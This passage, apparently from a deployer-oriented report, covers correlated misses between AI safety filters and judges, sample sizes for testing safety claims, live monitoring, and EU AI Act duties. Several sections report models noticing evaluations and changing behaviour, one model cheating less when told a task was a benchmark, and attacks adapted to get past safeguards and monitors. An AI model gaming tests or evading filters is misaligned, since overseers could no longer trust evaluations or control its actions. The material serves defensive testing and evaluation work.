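Yang tested whether the filter with the lowest miss rate is the best second filter for a deployer to add. For each possible group of three judges, Yang counted the dangerous actions that all three missed but an extra layer would have stopped. Added up over the four groups, the rule layer would have stopped 86 and a fourth judge would have stopped 22.

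Yang then added rules for cloud services. They cut the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the total stayed at 86. Nearly all the newly caught actions were ones that every judge already caught. A crude blocklist of 50 patterns, which missed 85.7% of the dangerous actions on its own, still added nine.

These totals depend on how a tester counts a verdict of "review", which passes the action to a person. GPT-5.5 gave this verdict for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. It misses 1.4% of dangerous actions if a person is there to stop those 47, the best rate of any layer, and 9.8%, an ordinary rate, if nobody is. The totals of 86 and 22 assume that nobody is there, and with a reviewer they become 31 and 21. Five of Yang's conclusions reverse depending on the count, each favouring GPT-5.5 when a review counts as a catch. A clinic whose assistant answers patients at night, with no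 staff on duty, should count reviews as misses.

### Shared difficulty or shared mechanism?

Two judges might miss the same action because almost any check would miss it, or because language models share a particular weakness. A different kind of check helps much more if the cause is a shared weakness, so a deployer would like to know which it is.

Yang tried to separate the explanations by scoring each action's difficulty according to how many of the other layers missed it. Difficulty explained between 31.8% and 61.8% of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on whether the score included the rule layer and on how Yang counted reviews. When two other language models also miss an action, the score doesn't show whether the action is hard for everyone or only for language models. Yang also checked whether disguised commands were fooling two judges at once. Those commands fooled both judges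 less often than the others did, but the check included very few joint misses.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked a small model, Vicuna-7B, with 100 harmful requests, first without safeguards and then with each of seven safeguards in turn. Some requests work much more often than others, so even two runs of the same attack with no safeguard had a correlation of 0.62 in which requests succeeded. No pair of safeguards had a correlation measurably above that. When pairs with the one safeguard that blocked almost everything were left out, the difficulty of the requests explained 71% or 83% of the association between safeguards, depending on the method. They concluded that their experiment could not attribute the rest to the kinds of safeguard in each pair.

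A deployer can choose a filter well without settling this, by counting the harmful messages that get past the existing layers but that the candidate filter catches. A filter that catches such messages is useful, whatever the reason.

### Would a filter from another company help?

In Yang's data, buying the second model from a different company barely reduced shared mistakes. GPT-5.5 was less correlated with the Claude judges than they were with one another, but about half of that advantage disappeared under a stricter count, in which reviews no longer counted as catches. Yang then added a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek, using two of the three sets of examples. Under the stricter count, DeepSeek with GPT-5.5 was worth 1.26 layers and DeepSeek with each Claude model was worth 1.32 to 1.34, compared with 1.22 to 1.32 for pairs of Claude models.

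Other research also finds that models from different companies make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If that pattern continues, better models won't solve the problem and may make it worse.

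Kim and colleagues took the questions that both models got wrong and measured how often the wrong answers matched. This measure doesn't apply directly to filters, because two filters that let the same harmful message through have always made the same error. A deployer needs to know how often both filters miss the same message.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compares forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Part of the correlation is unavoidable because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, but that applies to people too.

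Asking the same model several times is an even weaker check. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined GPT-4.1's answers to science questions that were each asked fifty times. For 77% of the questions, the model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and for 48% of those questions, that answer was wrong.

### Attackers and unfamiliar material

Nobody in Yang's experiment was trying to get past the safety layers. An attacker who knows the rules can write a command that matches none of them, as well as text that misleads the judges. The score of 2 therefore applies to ordinary dangerous actions, and a deployer can infer little from it about someone looking for actions that every layer misses.

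Even without an attacker, the rules missed about 6% of dangerous actions in the two sets that Yang's project had used to tune or repair them, and 52.9% in a third set about cloud services and identity systems. Such a layer may fail independently of a judge, but it still lets through about half of what the judge misses. Yang also ran the rules and the Claude judges on commands collected by another team, and every layer missed most of them. On those commands, the rule pairs' misses were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

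Alotaibi and Ahmed used attacks that adapted to each safeguard, and the results varied widely with the attack. A filter that looks for improbable text blocked every prompt in one kind of attack and none in another. The strongest safeguard, a separate classifier, reduced the main attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, but a different attack with a thirtieth of the search effort got past it 19% of the time. Most of the other six safeguards barely affected the main attack, so a deployer using all seven would have been relying mostly on the classifier to stop it.

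### Choosing a second check that works differently

A second check helps most when it works differently from the first and performs well on the kinds of cases the deployer handles. Yang recommends choosing layers by how they work and then testing them together. Dung and Mai argue similarly that, in AI safety research, a safeguard that fails in different situations from the rest often deserves priority over a more reliable one that fails in the same situations.

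For the clinic, this is a reason to look beyond gpt-oss-safeguard, the classifier that checks messages against a written policy. Like the provider's classifier, it learned from text, and it may well misread the same ambiguous messages. A fixed rule that shows the emergency number whenever a message mentions chest pain works in a different way. So does a limit in the booking system that lets the assistant change only the current patient's appointments, because the limit holds whatever the model has misunderstood. (Yang tested only rules that match text, so nobody has yet measured with this method how independent such permission limits are.)

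A fixed rule that searches for "overdose" will miss a message from a patient who writes that she has taken the whole packet, but a language model will probably catch it. The clinic should therefore use fixed rules and a model together.

### What extra layers cost

Each added layer can also block harmless messages. Correlation between layers lets more harm through but reduces false alarms, because the layers block the same harmless messages. Two filters that each block 5% of harmless messages will together block 9.75% if they act independently, but only 5% if they always agree. A clinic that picks a very different second filter should therefore expect it to catch more harmful messages but also block more harmless ones from patients. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents an open filter for several languages, treats this trade-off as the main constraint on designing any such filter.

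Testing each layer separately can underestimate how often the full stack will refuse harmless requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed used the results for individual safeguards to predict that their full stack would refuse 60% of harmless test requests. It refused 83%, which would make most products unusable.

False-alarm rates can also change a lot with the testing conditions. In an early round of Yang's experiment, a judge recorded as Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 6 of the 379 harmless actions. In a later round, with the same recorded version but the tasks delivered differently, it flagged 76. A deployer can't rely on a published false-alarm rate any more than on a published refusal rate.

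Adding parts to a system also adds work and new ways for it to fail. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 airliner because keeping the teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which Boeing relied on to catch errors in the requirements. Airbus did use separately written software in several aircraft.

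The least visible drawback is that each company may take less care because it knows another is checking. Some early supporters of N-version programming, which runs several separately written programs and takes the majority answer, openly recommended taking less care. Knight and Leveson report the argument that each program could be less reliable than a program used alone would need to be, because the vote would make up the difference. One writer suggested buying programs by mail order from hobbyists.

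Correlation between the filters' misses makes that argument dangerous. Suppose a provider's filter misses 5% of harmful messages, and the provider relaxes it to 10% because deployers now run their own filters. The clinic adds a filter that also misses 10%, with a correlation of 0.43, the figure for Haiku and Opus. Together the two filters miss 4.9%, so the clinic is paying for a second filter while its patients are almost as exposed as before. None of these experiments measured whether AI companies relax their filters in this way, though legal rules that make deployers responsible for checking could give providers a reason to.

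## How can a deployer test a claim, and how many tests does it take?

A deployer such as a clinic can test a safety claim by sending its assistant realistic messages and counting the bad answers. A few hundred messages are enough to find a common failure. Showing that a failure is rare takes thousands, and for some claims no feasible number would be enough.

### Turning a claim into a test

Suppose the provider's system card says the model handles medical emergencies safely 99% of the time. The clinic can't check that figure directly because it doesn't have the provider's test cases or exact definition of a safe answer. It can check a statement of its own: "When a patient describes an emergency, the assistant's first reply gives the emergency number and does not suggest waiting for an appointment, in at least 99% of cases." A test can show this statement is false because it specifies the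 messages, the required behaviour and the rate. If the assistant fails the test, the clinic can't rely on the 99% figure in its own application, though the provider may still have measured it correctly.

The best test cases come from real patient messages. Before launch, the clinic can use old emails to reception and notes of phone calls, with the names removed. After launch, it can use the assistant's own conversations, if privacy rules allow. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes OpenAI's test of a similar method. The researchers took conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message and had the new model write the next answer. They then counted 20 kinds of failure.

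Over three releases, the predicted failure rates had a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, with the rates OpenAI later measured in ChatGPT. In the 13 cases where a failure's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replayed conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change 12 times, compared with 7 times for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, where rates changed little, the method's forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same.

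The clinic needs difficult cases too, such as a patient who mentions an overdose in passing, but the failure rate on those is not the rate patients will experience. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes correcting for this by weighting each class of test case by how often it occurs in real use. Suppose the assistant fails on 1 of 500 plainly worded emergencies and 20 of 500 indirect ones. The raw failure rate is 2.1%. If 95% of real emergencies are plainly worded, the weighted rate is 0.95 × 0.2% + 0.05 × 4%, or 0.39%. The test set should also include harmless messages that resemble dangerous ones, such as "this wait is killing me."

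Each case then goes through the whole application, with the real instructions, leaflets and filters, and a copy of the booking system so that nobody loses an appointment. Small differences between the test and the live service can spoil the result. Williams and colleagues made their largest error when predicting how often GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real figure was 35.2, apparently because their test set-up did not match the live one. Stanford HAI's *Request for Comment on the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute’s Draft Document* (2024) cites a study in which changes to the formatting of prompts moved a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

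Before anyone sees the answers, the clinic writes down what counts as a failure and how many failures it will accept. A sensible limit depends on how much harm the clinic could tolerate. If patients send 200 messages a day and 1% describe an emergency, that is 730 emergencies a year. The provider's 99% success rate would mean about seven mishandled emergencies a year, which may be too many. A failure rate of 0.1% would mean fewer than one.

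A member of staff who spends 30 seconds on each answer can grade 3,000 answers in 25 hours. A language model is much faster, but it may share the assistant's blind spots, so staff need to check its grades.

The clinic keeps the finished set as a regression test and runs it again after any change to the model, instructions, leaflets or filters. It also runs the set on a schedule, since the provider may change something without notice. The clinic should add new failures from real use, but it has to keep a core of cases unchanged so that results remain comparable. Hiding some cases from the people who write the assistant's instructions also helps, because they might otherwise fix the assistant's responses to those exact messages and little else.

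### How many cases are enough?

If the assistant fails on a share p of cases, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, this is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or just under 5%, and it is lower still for any higher p. If all 3,000 tests pass, the clinic can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. In general, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n tests with no failures is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces the formal version of this rule to a paper from 1983.

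Failures raise the limit to about 4.7/n after one and 7.8/n after three:

| Failure rate to rule out | Cases needed with no failures | With one failure | With three failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 300 | 475 | 775 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,750 | 7,750 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,500 | 77,500 |
| 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 300,000 | 475,000 | 775,000 |

The test in the left-hand column needs the fewest cases, but good systems often fail it. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half of what the clinic will accept, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without a failure. The clinic can instead plan for 7,750 cases and allow up to three failures, a test this assistant would pass about 46% of the time. The clinic can't start with 3,000 cases, see a failure and keep adding cases until the total looks acceptable, because the 95% confidence level no longer holds if the stopping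 point depends on the results.

A regression test asks whether the failure rate has changed, and small changes are expensive to detect. The usual formula for the number of cases in each round is

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the old and new failure rates. The 7.84 comes from accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm and asking for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of noticing a real change. For a rise from 1% to 2%, n = 7.84 × 0.0295 ÷ 0.0001, or about 2,300 cases per round.

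The formula assumes that each round uses different cases. Running the same cases twice can require far fewer of them, because the clinic can look for individual cases that used to pass and now fail. If the old failures all remain and another 1% of cases start to fail, about 800 cases give the same power. If many results flip in both directions, most of that reduction disappears.

Large changes are easy to catch. Fewer than 40 cases per round would usually reveal a drop in refusals from 87.0% to 57.5%, as in the medical fine-tuning by Seth and colleagues. A clinic that can't run thousands of cases should still run a few dozen.

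### Why 3,000 tests may count as 100

All these figures assume that the tests are independent, which is easy to get wrong. A clinic might write 100 messages and have a language model reword each one 30 times. If the assistant understands one version, it will probably understand the other 29, so the extra versions add little information. Statisticians estimate the effective number of cases as

n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

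where m is the number of versions of each message and ρ measures how similar their results are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With m = 30 and ρ = 0.5, 3,000 cases are worth about 194, and a clean run supports a failure rate below 1.5% instead of 0.1%. A clean run also gives no clue to the value of ρ, since every result is the same. The cautious choice is to count only the 100 original messages, which gives a limit of 3%.

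A single test can miss a failure because the model's answers vary randomly between runs. A message that gets a dangerous answer one time in five will pass a single test 80% of the time. It takes 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. The clinic should run those repeats for its most serious cases, but count all 14 runs of a message as one case when it calculates the upper limit. Random variation can also make a changed answer look like a regression when the model hasn't become worse.

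Grading mistakes also make tests less informative. If the grader catches only 80% of bad answers, 3,000 cases with no flagged failures support a failure rate below 0.125%, not 0.1%. False alarms do more damage when the clinic is looking for changes. If a grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of good answers, a real rise from 1% to 2% would look like a rise from 2.9% to 3.8%, and detecting it would take about 6,500 cases per round instead of 2,300.

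Staff can remove most of the false alarms by rereading every flagged answer. They need a separate check to find out what the grader misses, such as adding 30 deliberately bad answers to the ones it grades. If the grader catches all 30, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 10% on its miss rate for bad answers of that kind.

### Public benchmarks and free tools

Public benchmarks save deployers from writing their own test cases, and some are large enough to test for common failures. Kaur calculates that a clean result on 299 independent prompts is enough to rule out a 1% failure rate, and AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520. But a clean result on AdvBench provides little evidence about lower rates. If a model's true failure rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, and both seem equally likely beforehand, 520 clean answers reduce the probability of the higher rate only from 50%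 to about 43%. Kaur checked eight public test suites and found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

Public benchmarks have weaknesses besides their size. Stanford HAI cites a 2024 analysis that found earlier safety datasets contained too many cases of some narrow types of harm. No public set includes the clinic's leaflets or booking rules. Benchmarks are most useful for rejecting a clearly unsuitable model before the clinic spends time on its own test cases.

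WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, is closer to real use. For *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), OpenAI researchers replayed about 100,000 of these conversations through five newer models and compared the failure rates with those in live ChatGPT traffic. The replayed rates were typically off by a factor of about three, and 95% were within a factor of 11, which is accurate enough to tell a common failure from a rare one. For the six kinds of failure most relevant to agents, such as lying about the use of a tool, the errors were about 37 times larger. The clinic could therefore use WildChat to learn something about how a model chats with patients, but very little about how it handles appointments.

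Sheahan and Carroll also ranked 15 models from four companies, using an OpenAI model as the judge. Replacing the judge with another OpenAI model reversed the order of only 5 of the 105 pairs of models. This shows the ranking was stable, but the researchers acknowledge that both judges could still favour OpenAI's models.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) offers free software for running the tests, called Inspect, and in June 2026 it announced that it was releasing more of the tools behind its own evaluations. Inspect records which model produced each answer, which matters when a provider uses fallbacks. According to *Fallbacks*, a page of AISI's documentation for Inspect, a refusal by one of Anthropic's classifiers is normally scored and typically gets zero, so it looks the same as a failure to do the task. In a test of refusals, the same event could look like a success for the model,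 even though the classifier was responsible. The fail_on_refusal setting makes Inspect report these cases as errors. By default, the first error stops the whole test, so the clinic would also have to set Inspect to continue after errors. Inspect's automatic fallback works only with Anthropic's own API, and a clinic that reaches Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft gets a warning instead.

### Watching the live service

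Failure rates can change while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI found that the rate of a typical kind of failure varied more during one model's time in service than between one model and the next. Changes to the hidden instructions may explain some of this. The results of a test before launch therefore go out of date fairly soon, and the clinic needs a way to notice problems between regression tests.

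Besides logging the requested and served models, the clinic should track refusals. With 1,400 messages a week and a usual refusal rate of 2%, it would expect 28 refusals a week, with a standard deviation of about five. An alert set three standard deviations either way, below 12 or above 44, would rarely go off by chance. Someone should also read the refusals, because providers sometimes knowingly let their filters block harmless requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 says its classifiers will keep blocking "some benign or borderline uses" while the company improves them.

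Complaints are useful, but they miss some failures. A patient whose booking fails will complain, but one who receives calm, plausible and wrong advice may never find out. To catch those answers, staff have to read conversations that nobody has complained about. A random sample of 50 a week adds up to 2,600 a year, and if all of them are fine, the average failure rate over the year is probably below 0.12%. If only a single week's 50 are considered, the rate for that week is probably below about 6%. The sample would contain an emergency only every other week, so staff should also read every conversation that triggers the emergency rule, which would be about 14 a week.

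To check a filter that patients seldom trigger, the clinic can send 20 requests a week that it should block and set an alert for when it blocks fewer than 15. If the filter normally blocks 95% of these requests, false alarms would be extremely rare. If the rate fell to 50%, the clinic would have a 98% chance of noticing in the first week.

### Could testing get the clinic's account suspended?

A provider's monitoring system may not be able to tell a tester from an attacker. OpenAI advises developers to attack their own applications, but its page on safety checks lists no exception for tests. A developer who repeatedly sends high-risk test requests could therefore get errors and a warning email, and then lose access.

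OpenAI's checks currently target biology and chemistry, so a few hundred messages about dizziness and overdoses are unlikely to get a company into trouble with OpenAI. A company that tested the biology filter itself would be taking a real risk. OpenAI has a special access programme for life-science work that needs a less restricted service, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to test the normal safeguards.

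In October 2026, a developer using Google's AI services complained that an automatic system had suspended an app during safety testing. One complaint isn't enough to establish the cause or how often this happens.

Researchers have asked for clearer protection for years. In 2024, Stanford HAI recommended that providers say which of their terms do not apply to good-faith research, explain their enforcement decisions and let researchers appeal them. It was responding to draft US government guidelines that already proposed a "safe harbor" for outside safety research. Such protection would mainly cover researchers, so a deployer checking its own product would want the same protection in its contract.

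Until it has that, the clinic should ask the provider for written permission before it sends a large batch of hazardous requests, and say when the test will run and from which account. Test messages should carry a separate safety identifier so that a block affects the tester rather than a patient, though the whole organisation could still lose access. Creating new identifiers to get around blocks would defeat the identifiers' purpose and look like the evasion that OpenAI asks developers to prevent.

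### Claims that a deployer cannot test well

Deployers mostly can't test for rare catastrophic misuse. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 cases without a failure, and one person would need 2,500 hours to read the answers. Even OpenAI has this problem, since a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a replay of one million. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) estimates that showing a failure rate is below one in a billion takes roughly three billion runs without a failure.

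That paper also describes a way to test ordinary software with fewer runs. If a proof covers every input except a small remainder, only the remainder needs sampling. When the remainder is one input in a million, a failure rate of one in a thousand within it is enough to meet the one-in-a-billion target. Showing that takes about 3,000 runs without a failure instead of three billion. The paper's method needs somewhat more because it lets the tester check the result at any time. Nobody can prove such things about a large language model's answers, but programmers can sometimes prove them about the code around it. For example, the booking system limits which appointments the assistant can change, so the deployer doesn't need 300,000 tests of whether the model respects that limit.

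Misuse is also hard to sample because attackers look for weak spots and keep trying, rather than sending random messages. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, calculate what can be concluded about repeated attempts at a harmful four-step task when an AI agent has failed all ten tests of each step. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the results support the claim that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after each failure, they support that 1% limit for only ten attempts. Both figures assume that the agent never does better in real use than in the test.

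Skilled attackers can make a test more informative than a long list of prompts. In an illustration by Kaur, an attack method succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If the failure rate in question is 0.1%, one failed attack is as strong evidence of safety as about 4,400 prompts without a failure. A failed attack is evidence of safety only if the method succeeds more often against unsafe systems than safe ones, so a method that breaks 90% of both would provide none. A small clinic is unlikely to have people who can do this work, and has no good reason to employ them to test for bioweapons risks.

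Claims about training are hard to test for a different reason. If a provider says that it removed dangerous biology from the training data, the clinic can disprove the claim that the model lacks this knowledge by getting the model to produce some of it. Refusals can't confirm the claim, because a model that knows the answer can also refuse to give it. Testing the model also can't confirm who tested it before or how its training rewarded honesty. For these claims, a deployer has to rely on documents or on someone with inside access.

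### Models that suspect a test

A test is misleading if the model recognises it and behaves differently. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its thoughts. Switching to another provider may not help. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the American level within months.

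The 96% is easy to overinterpret, because a model can consider whether it is in a test without concluding that it is or changing its behaviour. The institute was also studying a different kind of product. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of frontier models working as agents on long tasks with growing autonomy. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) gives critical national infrastructure, AI safety research and financial services as examples of high-stakes settings. A patient asking for an appointment before Thursday gives the model much less reason to suspect a test.

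Realistic cases reduce the problem further. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test. It classified 99% to 100% of transcripts from ordinary benchmarks as tests, compared with 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones. The model mostly relied on obvious clues such as exam-style questions. A clinic can remove most of those clues by sending real messages, spelling mistakes included, through its normal application. However, GPT-5.2 is an older model, and newer ones may detect subtler clues.

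There is less agreement about how models act when they suspect a test. The usual fear is that they behave better when they think they are being tested. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a deceptive model could look harmless in tests and act differently once in use, and argues that outside testers need access to the model's internal workings to detect this. Deployers of closed models don't have that access. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs of a task designed to tempt it to cheat, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The post calls these results, which come from one task, very tentative.

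Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite at OpenAI, where all six models they studied behaved worse in safety tests than in comparable real work. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed the results a lot, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct. This may be compatible with the Fable 5.2 finding, since the line given to that model also hinted at what the benchmark measured. Either way, a deployer can't assume that a test always makes a model look safer than it is, and can't correct for a model's awareness of being tested by subtracting a fixed amount.

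Providers don't supply the correction either. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more out of 10 for test awareness in 43% of its audit transcripts, meaning that the awareness appeared to influence a specific choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

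The clinic can run a small version of the experiment. It sends the same few hundred cases twice, once as they are and once with a line saying this is a test of patient safety. A large difference between the two sets of answers would mean the assistant is sensitive to being tested, and the clinic should trust the assistant's test results less. No difference would be only mildly reassuring, because the model might have treated both sets as tests. Real conversations aren't tests, so the 50 that staff read each week are also the clinic's best check on whether the assistant behaves as it did in the test.

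## What do regulators require deployers to check?

Whether the clinic has a legal duty to test its assistant depends mainly on what the assistant does and who built it. The European Union's AI Act places the duty to test a high-risk system on its maker, starting in December 2027 at the earliest. American bank supervisors have long expected banks to check the models they buy, but their current guidance leaves out generative AI.

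### Model provider, downstream provider and deployer

The EU's definitions, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XII*, distinguish providers from deployers by whose name is on the product. A provider develops a model or system, or has one developed, and offers it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for non-personal purposes.

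If a software company builds the assistant on an OpenAI model and sells it to the clinic, OpenAI is the model provider, the software company is the downstream provider (the provider of the finished system), and the clinic is the deployer. If the clinic has the assistant built and launches it under its own name, the clinic is both the downstream provider and the deployer. The EU's definition of "deployer" is therefore narrower than the usual one, which also covers companies that build applications.

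The heaviest duties apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists uses that can make a system high-risk, including the triage of emergency patients. Annex I covers AI in regulated products, including medical devices that need an outside assessment. An assistant that only reschedules appointments probably falls under neither annex, but one that judges how urgently a patient needs care might fall under either. Duball reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that the Commission published draft guidelines on these categories on May 19, 2026.

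A company can also become the provider of a high-risk system without having built one. Under *Article 25*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, this happens when a company puts its name on an existing high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. For example, a clinic that bought a general chatbot for drafting letters and then used it to triage emergencies could take on the provider's duties.

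### What the model provider has to hand over

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires model providers to keep two sets of documents. The first describes the model's training, testing and evaluation results, and regulators can ask for it. The second is for companies that want to build the model into a system. It must give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to meet their own legal duties, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

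Annex XII sets the minimum contents of the set for downstream providers. These include the model's intended tasks, acceptable-use policy, release date, number of parameters, licence, input formats and size limits, the technical means needed to integrate it, and information about the training and testing data. They don't include refusal rates, a description of the provider's filters or evaluation results. Downstream providers would most want to see the evaluation results, but only the regulators' set must include them.

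A downstream provider could reasonably argue that nobody can understand a model's limitations without seeing some test results. But the list doesn't specify how much detail it could demand, and the system cards that large providers publish contain far more than Annex XII requires. A clinic that buys a finished assistant isn't entitled to these documents, because model providers must give them only to companies that build systems. Neither set is required for models with public weights and a free and open-source licence unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk, so a company that downloads a small open model may be entitled to nothing under this article.

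### What the maker of a high-risk system must establish

The European Commission's *Article 9* requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and to consider the effects on children and other vulnerable groups. The provider then has to test the system before launch against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. The article doesn't set a number, but a limit of one mishandled emergency in 1,000, set before testing, would fit that description.

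artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* adds that the system must be appropriately accurate, robust and secure, and must stay so throughout its life. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, notes that the technical documentation must also give the accuracy for specific groups of people on whom the system will be used. The clinic's Tamil-speaking patients could be such a group, in which case an average over all patients would not be enough.

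Both articles apply to the whole system, so a refusal rate measured on the model alone doesn't satisfy them.

### How far suppliers must cooperate

Article 25(4) requires a high-risk system's provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. It exempts suppliers of free and open-source components other than general-purpose models.

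A second rule applies when a company turns someone else's ordinary system into a high-risk one and so becomes its new provider. The 2026 amendments to the Act specify what the original provider must then give the company: sufficient technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access, including for testing and validation. This is the closest the Act comes to a right to re-verify. But the original provider doesn't have to give any of this if it has clearly said that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, so a company planning a triage assistant should first check the terms for such a statement.

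The written agreements will be hard to arrange in long supply chains. A company that rents a model through a cloud host may have no contract with the model's developer, and the operator of a search engine that the assistant uses may not know that it is part of a high-risk system. Schnurr proposes that each company get the information from its own supplier and pass it on, and that the legal duty bind only suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system. This would be easier to manage than dozens of separate agreements, but a developer two steps up the chain would owe the clinic's software company nothing directly. Schnurr acknowledges that the Act mostly does not address these earlier links. Apple and Microsoft helped support the project behind the paper, and large suppliers would benefit from the narrower reading.

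Schnurr also argues that a supplier may decline requests that aren't tied to a specific legal obligation. A request for "everything you have on safety" would probably fail that test. A request for the self-harm results for a named model version, with the filters that were active, is much harder to refuse if the downstream provider needs them to show robustness. The contract should also oblige the supplier to announce changes to the model and its filters, because a customer can't ask about an update it hasn't heard of.

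### Can a supplier's documents ever be enough?

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a study funded by Microsoft, gives three reasons why the company using an AI system may not know about its risks. The supplier may know of a risk and keep it confidential, or may not know that it has created one. The risk may also come from the way several companies' components interact, and appear only in use.

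Better documents solve only the first of these problems, because no supplier can document a fault that it hasn't noticed, or one that exists only once the clinic's leaflets and the model are combined. So for the maker of a high-risk system, documents can't replace a test of the assembled product, and nothing in Article 9 suggests that they can.

Testing can't fully replace documents either. Schnurr points out that performance tests on the finished system can in principle be done independently, but that suppliers may know about vulnerabilities those tests would miss. If a supplier tells a downstream provider that long conversations weaken a filter, the provider can test long conversations. Otherwise, it might send 3,000 single messages and miss the weakness.

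The AI Act imposes no general duty to test a system that isn't high-risk, so a company can lawfully launch one with the supplier's documents alone. The EU's general rules on market surveillance still apply, and Schnurr says these require a system's provider to inform the authorities if it has reason to believe the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights.

### What a deployer has to monitor

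A clinic that buys a finished high-risk assistant can leave pre-launch testing to the company that made it. The European Commission's *Article 26* instead requires the clinic to follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it operates. If the clinic controls the input data, it must also make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative.

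If the clinic has reason to think the assistant may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it has to stop using it and inform the maker and the authorities without undue delay. After a serious incident, it has to inform the maker immediately, and then any importer or distributor and the authorities. It also has to store the automatic logs under its control for at least six months. A cloud host or model provider may hold many of the logs, so a clinic that wants them has to arrange access by contract.

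How much monitoring the clinic must do depends partly on the instructions for use, which are written by the company whose system it is monitoring. If the instructions require staff to read a weekly sample of conversations, the clinic must do so, but an instruction to "watch for unusual behaviour" leaves the duty vague. A clinic that checks little will seldom find a reason to suspend use of the system. The forthcoming guidelines could help by specifying what adequate monitoring instructions contain.

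### When fine-tuning makes a company a model provider

A clinic that fine-tunes a model will almost never take on the obligations of a model provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that companies don't automatically take on those obligations by modifying a model. According to the law firm CMS's summary, *General-purpose AI models*, the Commission's guidelines of July 18, 2025 treat a company as a provider only if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, that means using more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. Even then, the company's obligations cover only its modification.

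If the original figure is unknown, the company can use a third of the general threshold for these models, which is 10²³ operations. A clinic is nowhere near this. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text. One pass over 8,000 consultations of 500 tokens each, on a model with eight billion parameters, therefore takes

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁶) ≈ 2 × 10¹⁷ operations,

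which is about 170,000 times below the limit.

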